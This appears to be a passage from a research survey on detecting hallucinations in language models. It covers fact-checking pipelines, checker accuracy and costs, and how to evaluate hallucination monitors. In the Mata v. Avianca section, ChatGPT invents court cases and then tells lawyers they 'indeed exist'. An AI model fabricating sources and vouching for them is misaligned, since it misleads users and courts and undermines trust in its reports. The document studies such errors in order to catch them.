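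The additions to the prompts were artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the test with Alice's stated opinion, the probe might detect only whether her word matches the label at the end of the prompt. They speculate that further consistency conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people, and a mistaken person's beliefs can also be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, was motivated by the same problem. Rescaling removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect what the model knows.

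A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But labels record what people know, which may differ from the knowledge encoded in the model, and people can't supply reliable labels for questions beyond their own knowledge.

### Why a detector needs false examples

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask what kind of labels a detector needs. In their framework, a "world" is a set of true statements. The detector is given a list of possible worlds but is not told which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from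 some point on.

They prove that such a detector exists for a list of worlds only if some procedure can eventually identify the real world from true statements alone. Results from the 1960s to 1980s show that for most lists, no procedure can do this.

A small case shows why. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world all of them are true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. The model asserts every statement. Show the detector statement 1 again and again. If only statement 1 is true, the detector must eventually report a hallucination. As soon as it does, start showing statement 2 as well, and wait for the next report of a hallucination, which must come in case only the first two are true. If this goes on forever, the detector sees every statement, so the real world is the one in which all are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector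 has reported a hallucination infinitely often, so it has failed. (The paper's own example, in which world i contains the multiples of i, is not in fact impossible. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals i.)

True examples can rule out a candidate set of facts that omits one of them, but not a set that contains all of them plus additional claims. A detector that has seen only true examples therefore can't refute a false claim that is consistent with them.

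If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every list of worlds. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear in the labelled list.

The assumptions limit what either result implies in practice. Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts, assume that every example is correct and put no limit on time or computing power. They argue that the impossibility result is more convincing because these conditions make detection easier. But the detector must also succeed in every world on the list, whereas a real detector could be useful if it were right about most claims in the actual world. The framework also covers only whether a model ever hallucinates. Current models almost certainly do, and users want to know which claims are false.

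The positive result assumes a supply of correct labels that eventually covers every possible statement, and it doesn't specify how many labels would be enough. Karbasi and colleagues take it as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a rater's preference provides weaker information than a label marking a claim as false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, whether it can cope with wrong labels, and whether it could detect that the share of hallucinations exceeds a chosen limit.

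## What does fact-checking add, and where does it fail?

If a false claim fits everything else a model writes, only evidence from outside the model can refute it. Fact-checkers look for that evidence one claim at a time, so they can catch errors that coherence checks can't, but only if they find good evidence and interpret it correctly.

### One answer, checked claim by claim

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one answer began by saying that there is normally a fee. The paragraph below adds invented sentences to that answer so that it contains every kind of claim.

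> Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, and the hospital may also charge for treatment. The number is 119. Most foreign visitors know it, and the system is sensible.

A checker works through it in five steps.

1. Split the paragraph into claims that make sense alone. "To request one, call 119" becomes "The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119".
2. Decide which claims evidence could settle. Whether the system is sensible is a matter of opinion.
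3. Find evidence. Niwa and colleagues had a language model turn each claim into a search query, and kept up to ten results from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, such as those of government bodies and newspapers.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither, as of a stated date.
5. Combine the verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee | Refuted |
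| The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119 | Supported |
| Hospitals in Japan may charge ambulance patients for treatment | Supported |
| Most foreign visitors to Japan know the number | Not enough information, if no survey turns up |
| The system is sensible | None (opinion) |

The last step is to choose how to score the answer. Two of the four checkable claims are supported, so the score is 50%. Leaving out the unsettled claim raises it to 67%, and a rule that fails any answer containing a falsehood lowers it to zero. Neither percentage reflects the fact that the false claim is the one that answers the question. Niwa and colleagues therefore label each claim by its importance. All six models they tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but the gap was statistically significant for only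 three.

The claim that Japan charges for ambulances is consistent with the rest of the paragraph. Ambulances cost money in many countries, so a model could plausibly have learned to say they do in Japan too. If it made this claim in ten out of ten answers, its semantic entropy would be zero and the claim would pass every coherence test. Fact-checking catches the error, because the annotators found a page explaining that ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing.

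Looking up a claim does not always settle whether it is true. Across all 1,913 claims, the annotators found support for 49%, refuted 13% and lacked enough evidence for 29%. The other 9% had no truth value to check. The search returned at least one page from an approved domain for all but two claims, so evidence was usually insufficient because the pages were inconclusive.

### Court cases that never existed

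In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to prepare a filing. One of the cases the filing cited was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), as the law firm Proskauer recounts. The case doesn't exist, but the citation has a volume, page, court and year in the right format, and an airline is a suitable defendant. A search for that volume and page would have shown that the case wasn't there.

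According to Wikipedia's article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find several of the cases that the passenger's lawyers had cited. ChatGPT's answer to the passenger's lawyers had been that the cases "indeed exist". Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in his sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023).

Checking for coherence might have caught part of this fabrication. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers filed what they presented as excerpts from all but one of them. Castel called the legal analysis in the Varghese text "gibberish", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. A careful reader could have found such faults in the long text but not in the one-line citation.

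Court filings with hallucinated content have become common. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 court decisions worldwide about such content, around 90% of them from 2025. The figure comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. In October 2026, Vaquill found 1,492 entries in it for the United States alone, 587 of which listed a lawyer as the party responsible. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with a language model's help. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order for a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on fabricated material.

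### How closely automated checkers match people

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a measure that many later checkers build on. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and computes

FActScore = facts that a chosen source supports / all facts in the text

Freelance annotators checked biographies written by three systems against Wikipedia. They found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 72% in those by Perplexity, which searches the web. These scores measure support by Wikipedia, not truth in general. When two annotators checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

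The automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within 2 points of the human score. This closeness overstates its accuracy on single facts, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in the total. The researchers therefore also measured how well each method found the unsupported facts, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The checker in this comparison was a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

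| Method | F1, biographies by InstructGPT | F1, biographies by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every fact | 71 | 58 |
| Ask whether the fact is true, with no source | 61 | 52 |
| Compare the fact with other samples, as in SelfCheckGPT | 66 | 48 |
| Compare the fact with Wikipedia passages | 79 | 62 |
| The same, plus a test of how well each word fits Wikipedia's text | 83 | 71 |

This directly compares a coherence check with lookup on the same facts, and the coherence check did worse than flagging everything. The lookup methods had an advantage because Wikipedia supplied both their evidence and the correct labels, but a user would want a check against the source that defines the right answer. With ChatGPT as the checker, retrieval reached 88 and 80.

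SAFE (Wei and others, 2024) checks facts against the web instead of Wikipedia. It runs several Google searches for each fact and judges support from the snippets in the results. *FactAlign* (2024) repeated the procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two versions could still disagree on individual claims.

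Checking claims against snippets works badly on specialised material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI agents. SAFE's verdicts were right 55.9% of the time. The published results imply that about 60% of the sentences were supported, so always answering "supported" would have been more accurate. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported sentences, because the evidence for such claims is often spread across a document.

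Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each. Using the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, it was right 83.4% of the time. Some of that lead may come from how the test was made, because the experts had revised its labels after reading verdicts from two versions of DeepFact-Eval.

Google's FACTS benchmarks use model judges on a larger scale. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a request, and used three judges to decide whether every claim in the response was grounded in that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) changed the judges and added tests of image questions, recall and web search. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score across the four tests, 68.8%.

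Both teams compared their grounding judges with human ratings. The rates for the two later judges follow from their published precision and recall.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, first version | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second version | 51% | 17% |
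| GPT-5, second version | 32% | 27% |

The two versions used different test sets, so the table doesn't show whether judges improved. The later judges matched the human rating for 76% and 72% of responses. But 79% of those responses were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have matched more often. Averaging the judges' ratings over many responses may still rank models sensibly, but a pass from one of these judges is weak evidence that a single response is grounded.

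The search test suggests how much outside evidence can help. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. With a search tool, it answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly, declined to answer 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong.

### Why human agreement varies

Agreement between human checkers also depends heavily on the material. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with relevant degrees gave scientific claims the same label 72% of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa:

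κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between the annotators was only 0.30, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. VeriScore, an automated checker, agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. The 69% may be too high, because the annotators relied mainly on the search snippets that VeriScore had found.

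At the other extreme, *CAAFC* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.946 for agreement between the majority of three annotators and a group of language models. The comparison used the models' unanimous verdicts, and models are most likely to agree with each other and with people on clear-cut claims.

Even specialists miss errors. Huang and colleagues asked researchers with doctoral-level expertise to check reports in their own fields. The team hid 143 sentences with known answers among the rest, including 120 in which it had planted an error. The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable checking agents.

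### How checkers go wrong

Splitting a text into claims can remove the context needed to understand them, so DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report. But context can also mislead a checker. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, each claim with the passage that settled it, and the model labelled 54% of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93%, although the prompt told the model to judge only the claim. The model evidently treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

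Other mistakes come from missing evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by their best checker of single facts, and in 21 of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. The source itself can also be incomplete, wrong or inconsistent. When they searched the wider web for 30 facts unsupported by Wikipedia, all about obscure people, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir. Wikipedia also gave two starting years for an Australian ambassador's term, so a checker's verdict depended on which passage it retrieved.

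Niwa and colleagues estimate that the answers to 46% of their questions can change, for example when a company alters a policy. A fact-checker's verdict on such an answer holds only for a particular date. Stating the date in the prompt significantly changed the scores of three of the six models they tested. A checker that ignores the date may reject a claim that has recently become true or accept one that is no longer true.

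A checker may also wrongly report that a claim is supported, as the FACTS judges did when they passed ungrounded responses. A citation doesn't guarantee that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. A 2025 study by Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

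The errors hardest to notice are those that the checker shares with the model it checks. One biography described the architect Samuel Oboh as Nigerian. The Llama checker accepted this with no source, and again after comparing it with other samples. It even accepted the claim after retrieving passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between the name and the nationality, which the model that wrote the biography probably shared. (A Canadian can also be Nigerian, so the claim was unsupported rather than refuted.)

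Models tend to favour their own output, so checkers from a different developer may help. Cheng and colleagues use two judges partly for this reason. Human review also helps, but it misses some errors. In the first round of review in *DeepFact*, the expert and the agent were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden sentences, and the experts corrected none of the 16.

### What checking costs

The price depends on how far the checker has to look.

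| Who checks, and against what | Cost |
|---|---|
| One person, a biography against Wikipedia (Min and colleagues) | $4, or 10 to 15 cents per fact |
| Three people, a claim against approved web pages (Niwa and colleagues) | $7.50 per claim |
| DeepFact-Eval, a claim against web documents | $1.16 per claim |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | $0.21 per claim |

Answers in Niwa and colleagues' set contain 11.3 claims on average, so human checking costs about $85 per answer. DeepFact-Eval would cost about $13 per answer at its full price. Checking ten claims together is much cheaper, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

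Checking an article costs far more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an article of misinformation for 1.38 cents and that an AI agent's check of it costs 17.89 cents, about 13 times as much. Web searches account for about two thirds of the checking cost, so cheaper models would reduce it only partly. A checker with a limited budget has to select which claims to examine, and a coherence monitor might help it choose.

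### Is a document just another text to agree with?

One could object that fact-checking is itself a coherence test, because it compares a claim with a document rather than with the world, and the document can also be false. If agreement among a model's answers doesn't establish that they are true, it's not obvious why agreement with another text would.

Checking a model's answer against a good source adds evidence that doesn't come from the model. If Japan began to charge for ambulances, for example, officials would revise their web pages, whatever any language model had learned. A model's answers also depend on the facts, through its training text, but ten answers from the same model share every mistake made in writing that text or learning from it. Another sample from the model therefore provides less independent evidence than the source does.

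Bayes' theorem shows how much the route matters. As with the witnesses discussed earlier, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the source is to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Both probabilities here are for claims the model has already made. Suppose that half of the claims a model repeats consistently are true. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

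| Source | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Chance that the claim is true, if the source agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the model | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Often repeats the same misconceptions | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Copied from the model | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A source copied from the model adds nothing to a fact-check, however official it looks. Anyone who checked the original filing in *Mata v. Avianca* against the excerpts the lawyers later filed would have found texts for the cited cases, but those texts were also fabricated. Invented material can also spread into other people's documents. Castel notes that three of the fake cases appeared in the table of authorities of a later brief by the lawyers' own counsel, who caught and corrected the mistake.

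A source can also contain the same error as the model's answer without having copied it from the model, if both took it from an earlier text. A widespread misconception may appear on many pages and in the training data, so counting the pages that agree exaggerates the evidence. Similarly, Huang and colleagues point out that a paper cited in a research report may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or selected because it agrees.

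The reply to the objection therefore depends on facts about each source, such as who wrote it, when, and how they knew. It also depends on how the checker reads the source. In the Oboh example, the Wikipedia passage was independent of the model, but the checker's verdict still followed the association between name and nationality.

### Claims that nobody can look up

Some claims can't be checked when someone needs an answer. They include private facts, events that nobody recorded, forecasts and scientific questions that studies haven't addressed or have answered differently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can review existing research but can't run the experiment that would settle a question. Even among claims that directly answered a question, Niwa and colleagues' annotators lacked enough evidence for 140 of the 460 that had a truth value.

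A verdict of "not enough information" means that the search didn't find enough evidence to judge the claim, so a system shouldn't present the claim as either false or confirmed. A coherence monitor can still help if, for example, a model gives three different dates for one event. The system can then withhold the date or explain that the model's answers conflicted. Even if the answers all agree, the system should tell the user that it found no source.

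When a claim can't be checked, a model's confidence score can guide how strongly to caveat it, but the score can only be calibrated on claims that someone was able to check. Claims without a source are probably more obscure on average, and models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. A stated 90% should therefore count for less on those claims than on the questions used for calibration. Forecasts are an exception, because a developer can record the probabilities now and score them once the outcomes are known.

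When a mistake would do serious harm, a lack of evidence is enough reason to ask an expert, whatever the score. The expert may have access to something that isn't online, such as an archive, a patient or a laboratory. The request should include the sources already searched and any conflicting answers, because the specialists in *DeepFact* judged claims much better when they could examine an agent's evidence.

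## What test would show that a monitor adds value?

Looking up every claim takes a lot of work, so a coherence monitor could be useful by helping a checker decide where to look. Other signals can do that too, some with no extra work. The test is whether, for the same total effort, the monitor finds false claims that easier signals and the existing checks would have missed. Even a monitor that does much better than chance can fail this test.

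### A worked case with 1,000 claims

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a monitor flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 70 false claims and 90 true ones, 160 in all. The share of flagged claims that are false is the monitor's positive predictive value (PPV). If π is the base rate, s the share of false claims that the monitor flags and f the share of true claims that it flags, then

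PPV = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

which is 70/160, or 44%. The 840 unflagged claims include 30 false ones, or 3.6%.

A monitor adds value if it finds more falsehoods than a simpler method does with the same number of checks. Suppose someone can check 160 claims. They would find 16 falsehoods on average by choosing claims at random, 60 by choosing claims from the longest answers, and 70 by using the monitor. Because length is easy to measure, the monitor's added value is the 10 extra falsehoods it finds compared with choosing by length, rather than the 54 extra compared with choosing at random.

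The monitor's own cost reduces its advantage further. DeepFact-Eval, the document-reading checker, costs $1.16 per claim. If the monitor costs 10 cents per claim, running it on all 1,000 claims costs $100, which would pay for 86 more checks. Someone who had already checked the 160 claims from the longest answers could use that money to check 86 of the other 840, and would find about four of the 40 remaining falsehoods even by choosing at random. The monitor would then find only about six more falsehoods than this alternative. Its advantage shrinks again if an existing routine, such as looking up every legal citation, already catches some of the same errors.

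The table repeats the case with a base rate of 1%.

| | 100 of 1,000 claims false | 10 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 160 | 106 |
| False claims among the flagged | 70 (44%) | 7 (6.6%) |
| False claims among the unflagged | 30 (3.6%) | 3 (0.34%) |
| Falsehoods found by checking as many at random | 16 | 1 |
| Checks for each falsehood found | 2.3 | 15 |

The monitor's AUROC is 0.80 in both columns, but at the lower base rate it raises 14 false alarms for every falsehood it flags, so users may stop paying attention to it.

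Systems that consult evidence can also have a modest PPV. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated verifier compared claims with clinical guidelines, and only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations. Two independent verifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505.

### Labels that penalise long answers

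To score a monitor, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies have decided this with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order, and computes

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A common rule counts an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "1998", the answer "1998" scores 1. The answer "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998" scores 2 × 1/(7 + 1) = 0.25, so the rule counts it as wrong.

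*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with the judgements of three people on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. When ROUGE-L labelled an answer wrong, the people agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. The researchers chose a sample in which the two methods often disagreed, so ROUGE-L is probably more accurate on ordinary answers than this result suggests.

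They then tested several detectors with both sets of labels. The AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, fell the most. For Mistral on NQ-Open, it was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's, a fall of 31%. (The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score.) Semantic entropy's AUROC was more stable. Averaged over three question sets, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

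ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, so its labels favour any detector that responds to length. Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across sampled answers, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Duplicating the sentences in Mistral's answers added no facts but raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

Answers that the judge labelled wrong also tended to be longer, so length is a real signal as well as a source of bias. The table gives AUROCs based on the judge's labels, averaged over the three question sets.

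| Signal | Answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of several answers | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Semantic entropy did better than length on average for both models, although the paper's claim that length can match or beat it holds on some question sets. Semantic entropy's advantage over the length of a single answer was 0.10 for Llama and 0.04 for Mistral, but it requires ten extra answers. For Llama, it did slightly worse than perplexity, which requires none.

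Model judges may prefer longer answers or answers from similar models, and any labelling errors carry over into the AUROC, according to *Efficient Confidence Evaluation in NLG with Gold-Standard Correctness Labels* (2025). A preference for long answers would make length look like a weaker sign of error than it is. A simple check by hand can matter, as Meyer and colleagues found when they reviewed the answers marked wrong.

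### Text that the model did not write

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put ready-made answers in the prompt. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. On these datasets, a detector reads the activations of a model processing text it didn't write. The detector can score well by picking up differences in wording between the true and false answers, even if it couldn't detect the model's own errors.

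To show how well wording alone can identify false answers, the researchers built a control that uses only the text similarity between the false and reference answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to any model. The control needs the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't normally have, so its score doesn't prove that any particular detector relied on wording.

Rerunning the test on answers the model writes itself provides better evidence. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on the model's own. The paper puts the inflation at up to 0.43, but the drop in this direct test was 0.34. Inflation may not explain all of that drop, since a model's own errors may be harder to detect than errors written for a test.

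The other two datasets don't put answers in the prompt. One is RAGTruth, in which experts labelled responses that models had based on supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54, P(True) 0.55 and token probability 0.52. But their main results table lists 0.39 for one probe and 0.78 for another, which measures how activations vary over ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, a signal of instability worked on this dataset. The paper also gives two AUROCs for DRIFT on the same medical dataset, 0.55 and 0.89, so its individual figures need replication.

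These results come from Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than RAGTruth, so the model was probably reading other models' text here too. That might partly explain the low scores. Judges that assess the text itself have done better. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two judges reached 79% and 86% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong responses) on the part of RAGTruth where models turn structured data into prose.

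On HaluBench, the remaining dataset, DRIFT and an older supervised probe both scored 0.91, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. HaluBench's labels come from an automated judge, and the wording control still scored 0.77. Combining four detectors raised the best score on HaluBench from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered the best score on RAGTruth from 0.57 to 0.51.

### Detectors that recognise the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found another shortcut in RAGTruth. The dataset's responses come from three tasks. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of responses when turning data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A rule that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. The two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's attention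 and other internal signals, scored 0.73 and 0.75.

ReDeEP did much worse within each task than it did overall. The version with an overall AUROC of 0.73 scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-prose responses. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, most of the overall score came from telling the tasks apart, which a user could do by reading the prompt.

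The researchers also fitted detectors to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Detector, LLaMA-2 7B | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA, a supervised probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Every detector fell close to chance on the new dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got a similar result with DRIFT, whose AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.52 when they trained it on HaluBench and tested it on RAGTruth. A coherence monitor that needs no training may transfer better, but someone still has to choose its cut-off, which may suit one kind of question and not another.

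### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows how many falsehoods a user would let through at a particular cut-off, which an AUROC doesn't. Coverage is the share of claims that the monitor lets through, and risk is the share of those that are false. In the worked case with 100 false claims, the monitor's coverage is 84% and its risk is 3.6%. Random flags would leave the risk at 10% whatever the coverage, and a perfect monitor would reach zero risk at 90% coverage. An accuracy–rejection curve gives the same information, because accuracy is 1 − risk and rejection is 1 − coverage.

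Researchers often reduce the whole curve to one number. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the prediction–rejection ratio, which compares areas under accuracy–rejection curves:

ratio = (area for the monitor − area for random flags) / (area for a perfect monitor − area for random flags)

In the worked case, the ratio is 0.62 for the monitor and 0.51 for length, if neither signal ranks claims within the flagged and unflagged groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists coverage at a required accuracy, a measure closer to a user's decision. A user who needs 96% accuracy can let 84% of the claims through, but one who needs 98% has to check everything because this monitor has no stricter cut-off.

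Coarse scores also make the area under the curve unreliable, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) showed in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when it classified texts as positive or negative, and more than half were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of its predictions left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

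Many programs draw a straight line between such points, as if a user could choose any position along it. Suppose a model's sampled answers all agree on 80% of questions, and 90% of those unanimous answers are right. The strictest real cut-off rejects 20% of the answers. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything, so a straight line between those two points gives an average accuracy of 95%. A stepped curve stays at 90%. The straight line therefore adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the area under the curve, which represents accuracy that no user could get.

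The choice changed which method looked best. The table gives averages over four classification tasks.

| Signal, Qwen3-32B | Cost relative to a bare answer | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 4.0 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7 | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four answers | 6.8 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 1.0 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

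Agreement had the largest area of the five methods when the researchers used straight lines, and the smallest when they used steps. They also improved stated confidence without extra requests, by using the probabilities a model gives to other digits when it writes "95" to compute an average. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each task and an area of 0.736, at a relative cost of 1.7. The tasks involved sorting texts into categories, so the order of the methods may differ for factual claims. Even so, a fair test of a coherence monitor should include this stronger version of stated confidence wherever token probabilities are available.

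A good accuracy–rejection curve also doesn't prove that a monitor works in use. *CUSP* (2026) points out that the area under the curve is an offline measure and doesn't by itself demonstrate a working abstention policy.

### Net benefit

The right cut-off depends on how much harm a missed falsehood does. Net benefit, a measure that medical researchers use to assess diagnostic tests, puts that harm on the same scale as the cost of a needless check:

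net benefit = false claims caught − w × true claims checked

Here w is the cost of checking a true claim, as a fraction of the benefit of catching a false one. A claim is worth checking if its chance of being false is above w/(1 + w). The table applies this to the worked case with 100 false claims, leaving out the cost of running the monitor.

| Check a claim if its chance of being false is above | Check everything | Check what the monitor flags | Check the longest answers | Check nothing |
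|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (w = 1/49) | 81.6 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 0 |
| 20% (w = 1/4) | −125 | 47.5 | 35 | 0 |
| 50% (w = 1) | −800 | −20 | −40 | 0 |

The user should check every claim if a missed falsehood is very harmful, because even the unflagged claims are then risky enough to be worth checking, and should check none if a falsehood does little harm. The monitor has the highest net benefit only when the threshold for checking a claim is between 3.6% and 44%, the shares of false claims in its unflagged and flagged groups. If only 1% of claims are false, that range is 0.34% to 6.6%. A hospital and a trivia website could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the value of the same monitor on the same text.

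### Does the monitor add information?

The difference between 70 falsehoods and 60 doesn't show whether the monitor and length flag the same ones. Suppose their flags are statistically independent both among false claims and among true claims.

| Flagged by | Claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Monitor only | 108 | 28 | 26% |
| Length only | 108 | 18 | 17% |
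| Neither | 732 | 12 | 1.6% |

The monitor adds a lot here. Among the 160 claims from long answers, 81% of those it flags are false, compared with 17% of the rest. If the monitor mostly responded to length, the two shares would be nearly the same, and its AUROC of 0.80 would mostly reflect information the user already had.

With several baselines, researchers can test this with a regression. They first predict whether a claim is false from the baselines alone, then add the monitor's score:

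log odds(false) = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × popularity + β₃ × token probability + β₄ × stated confidence + γ × monitor score

Evaluators should compare the versions with and without the monitor on new claims, since an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data that produced it. A lower Brier score or log loss with the monitor would show that it adds information. To judge whether the improvement is large enough to justify using the monitor, evaluators should also count how many more falsehoods they find with it on the same budget.

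### A study design

The study should use answers from the model and prompts that people will use, because supplied text allows the shortcuts found in *PARALLAX*. Researchers would split the answers into claims and have at least two people check each claim against outside evidence, with a third to settle disagreements. The checkers should not see the monitor's output, and they need time for research. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that medical experts needed information beyond what they already knew for 12% of decisions, and that they missed both major and minor errors on a first pass.

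The people who label the claims must check unflagged claims too. If they check only flagged claims, the study can measure the monitor's PPV but not how many falsehoods it misses.

At a minimum, the baselines should include answer length, topic popularity, token probability and stated confidence. Some of these simple signals did better than agreement among answers in tests by Cheang and colleagues and by Meyer and colleagues. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing any new detector with naïve rules based on features of the dataset.

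Researchers should finalize the monitor, its cut-off and the main comparison before anyone looks at the test labels. They should then test the monitor on subjects and prompts that they didn't use to choose the cut-off. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination can still give different scores when the prompt is reworded. Researchers should also report results for each subject separately, so that differences in base rate don't inflate the overall score.

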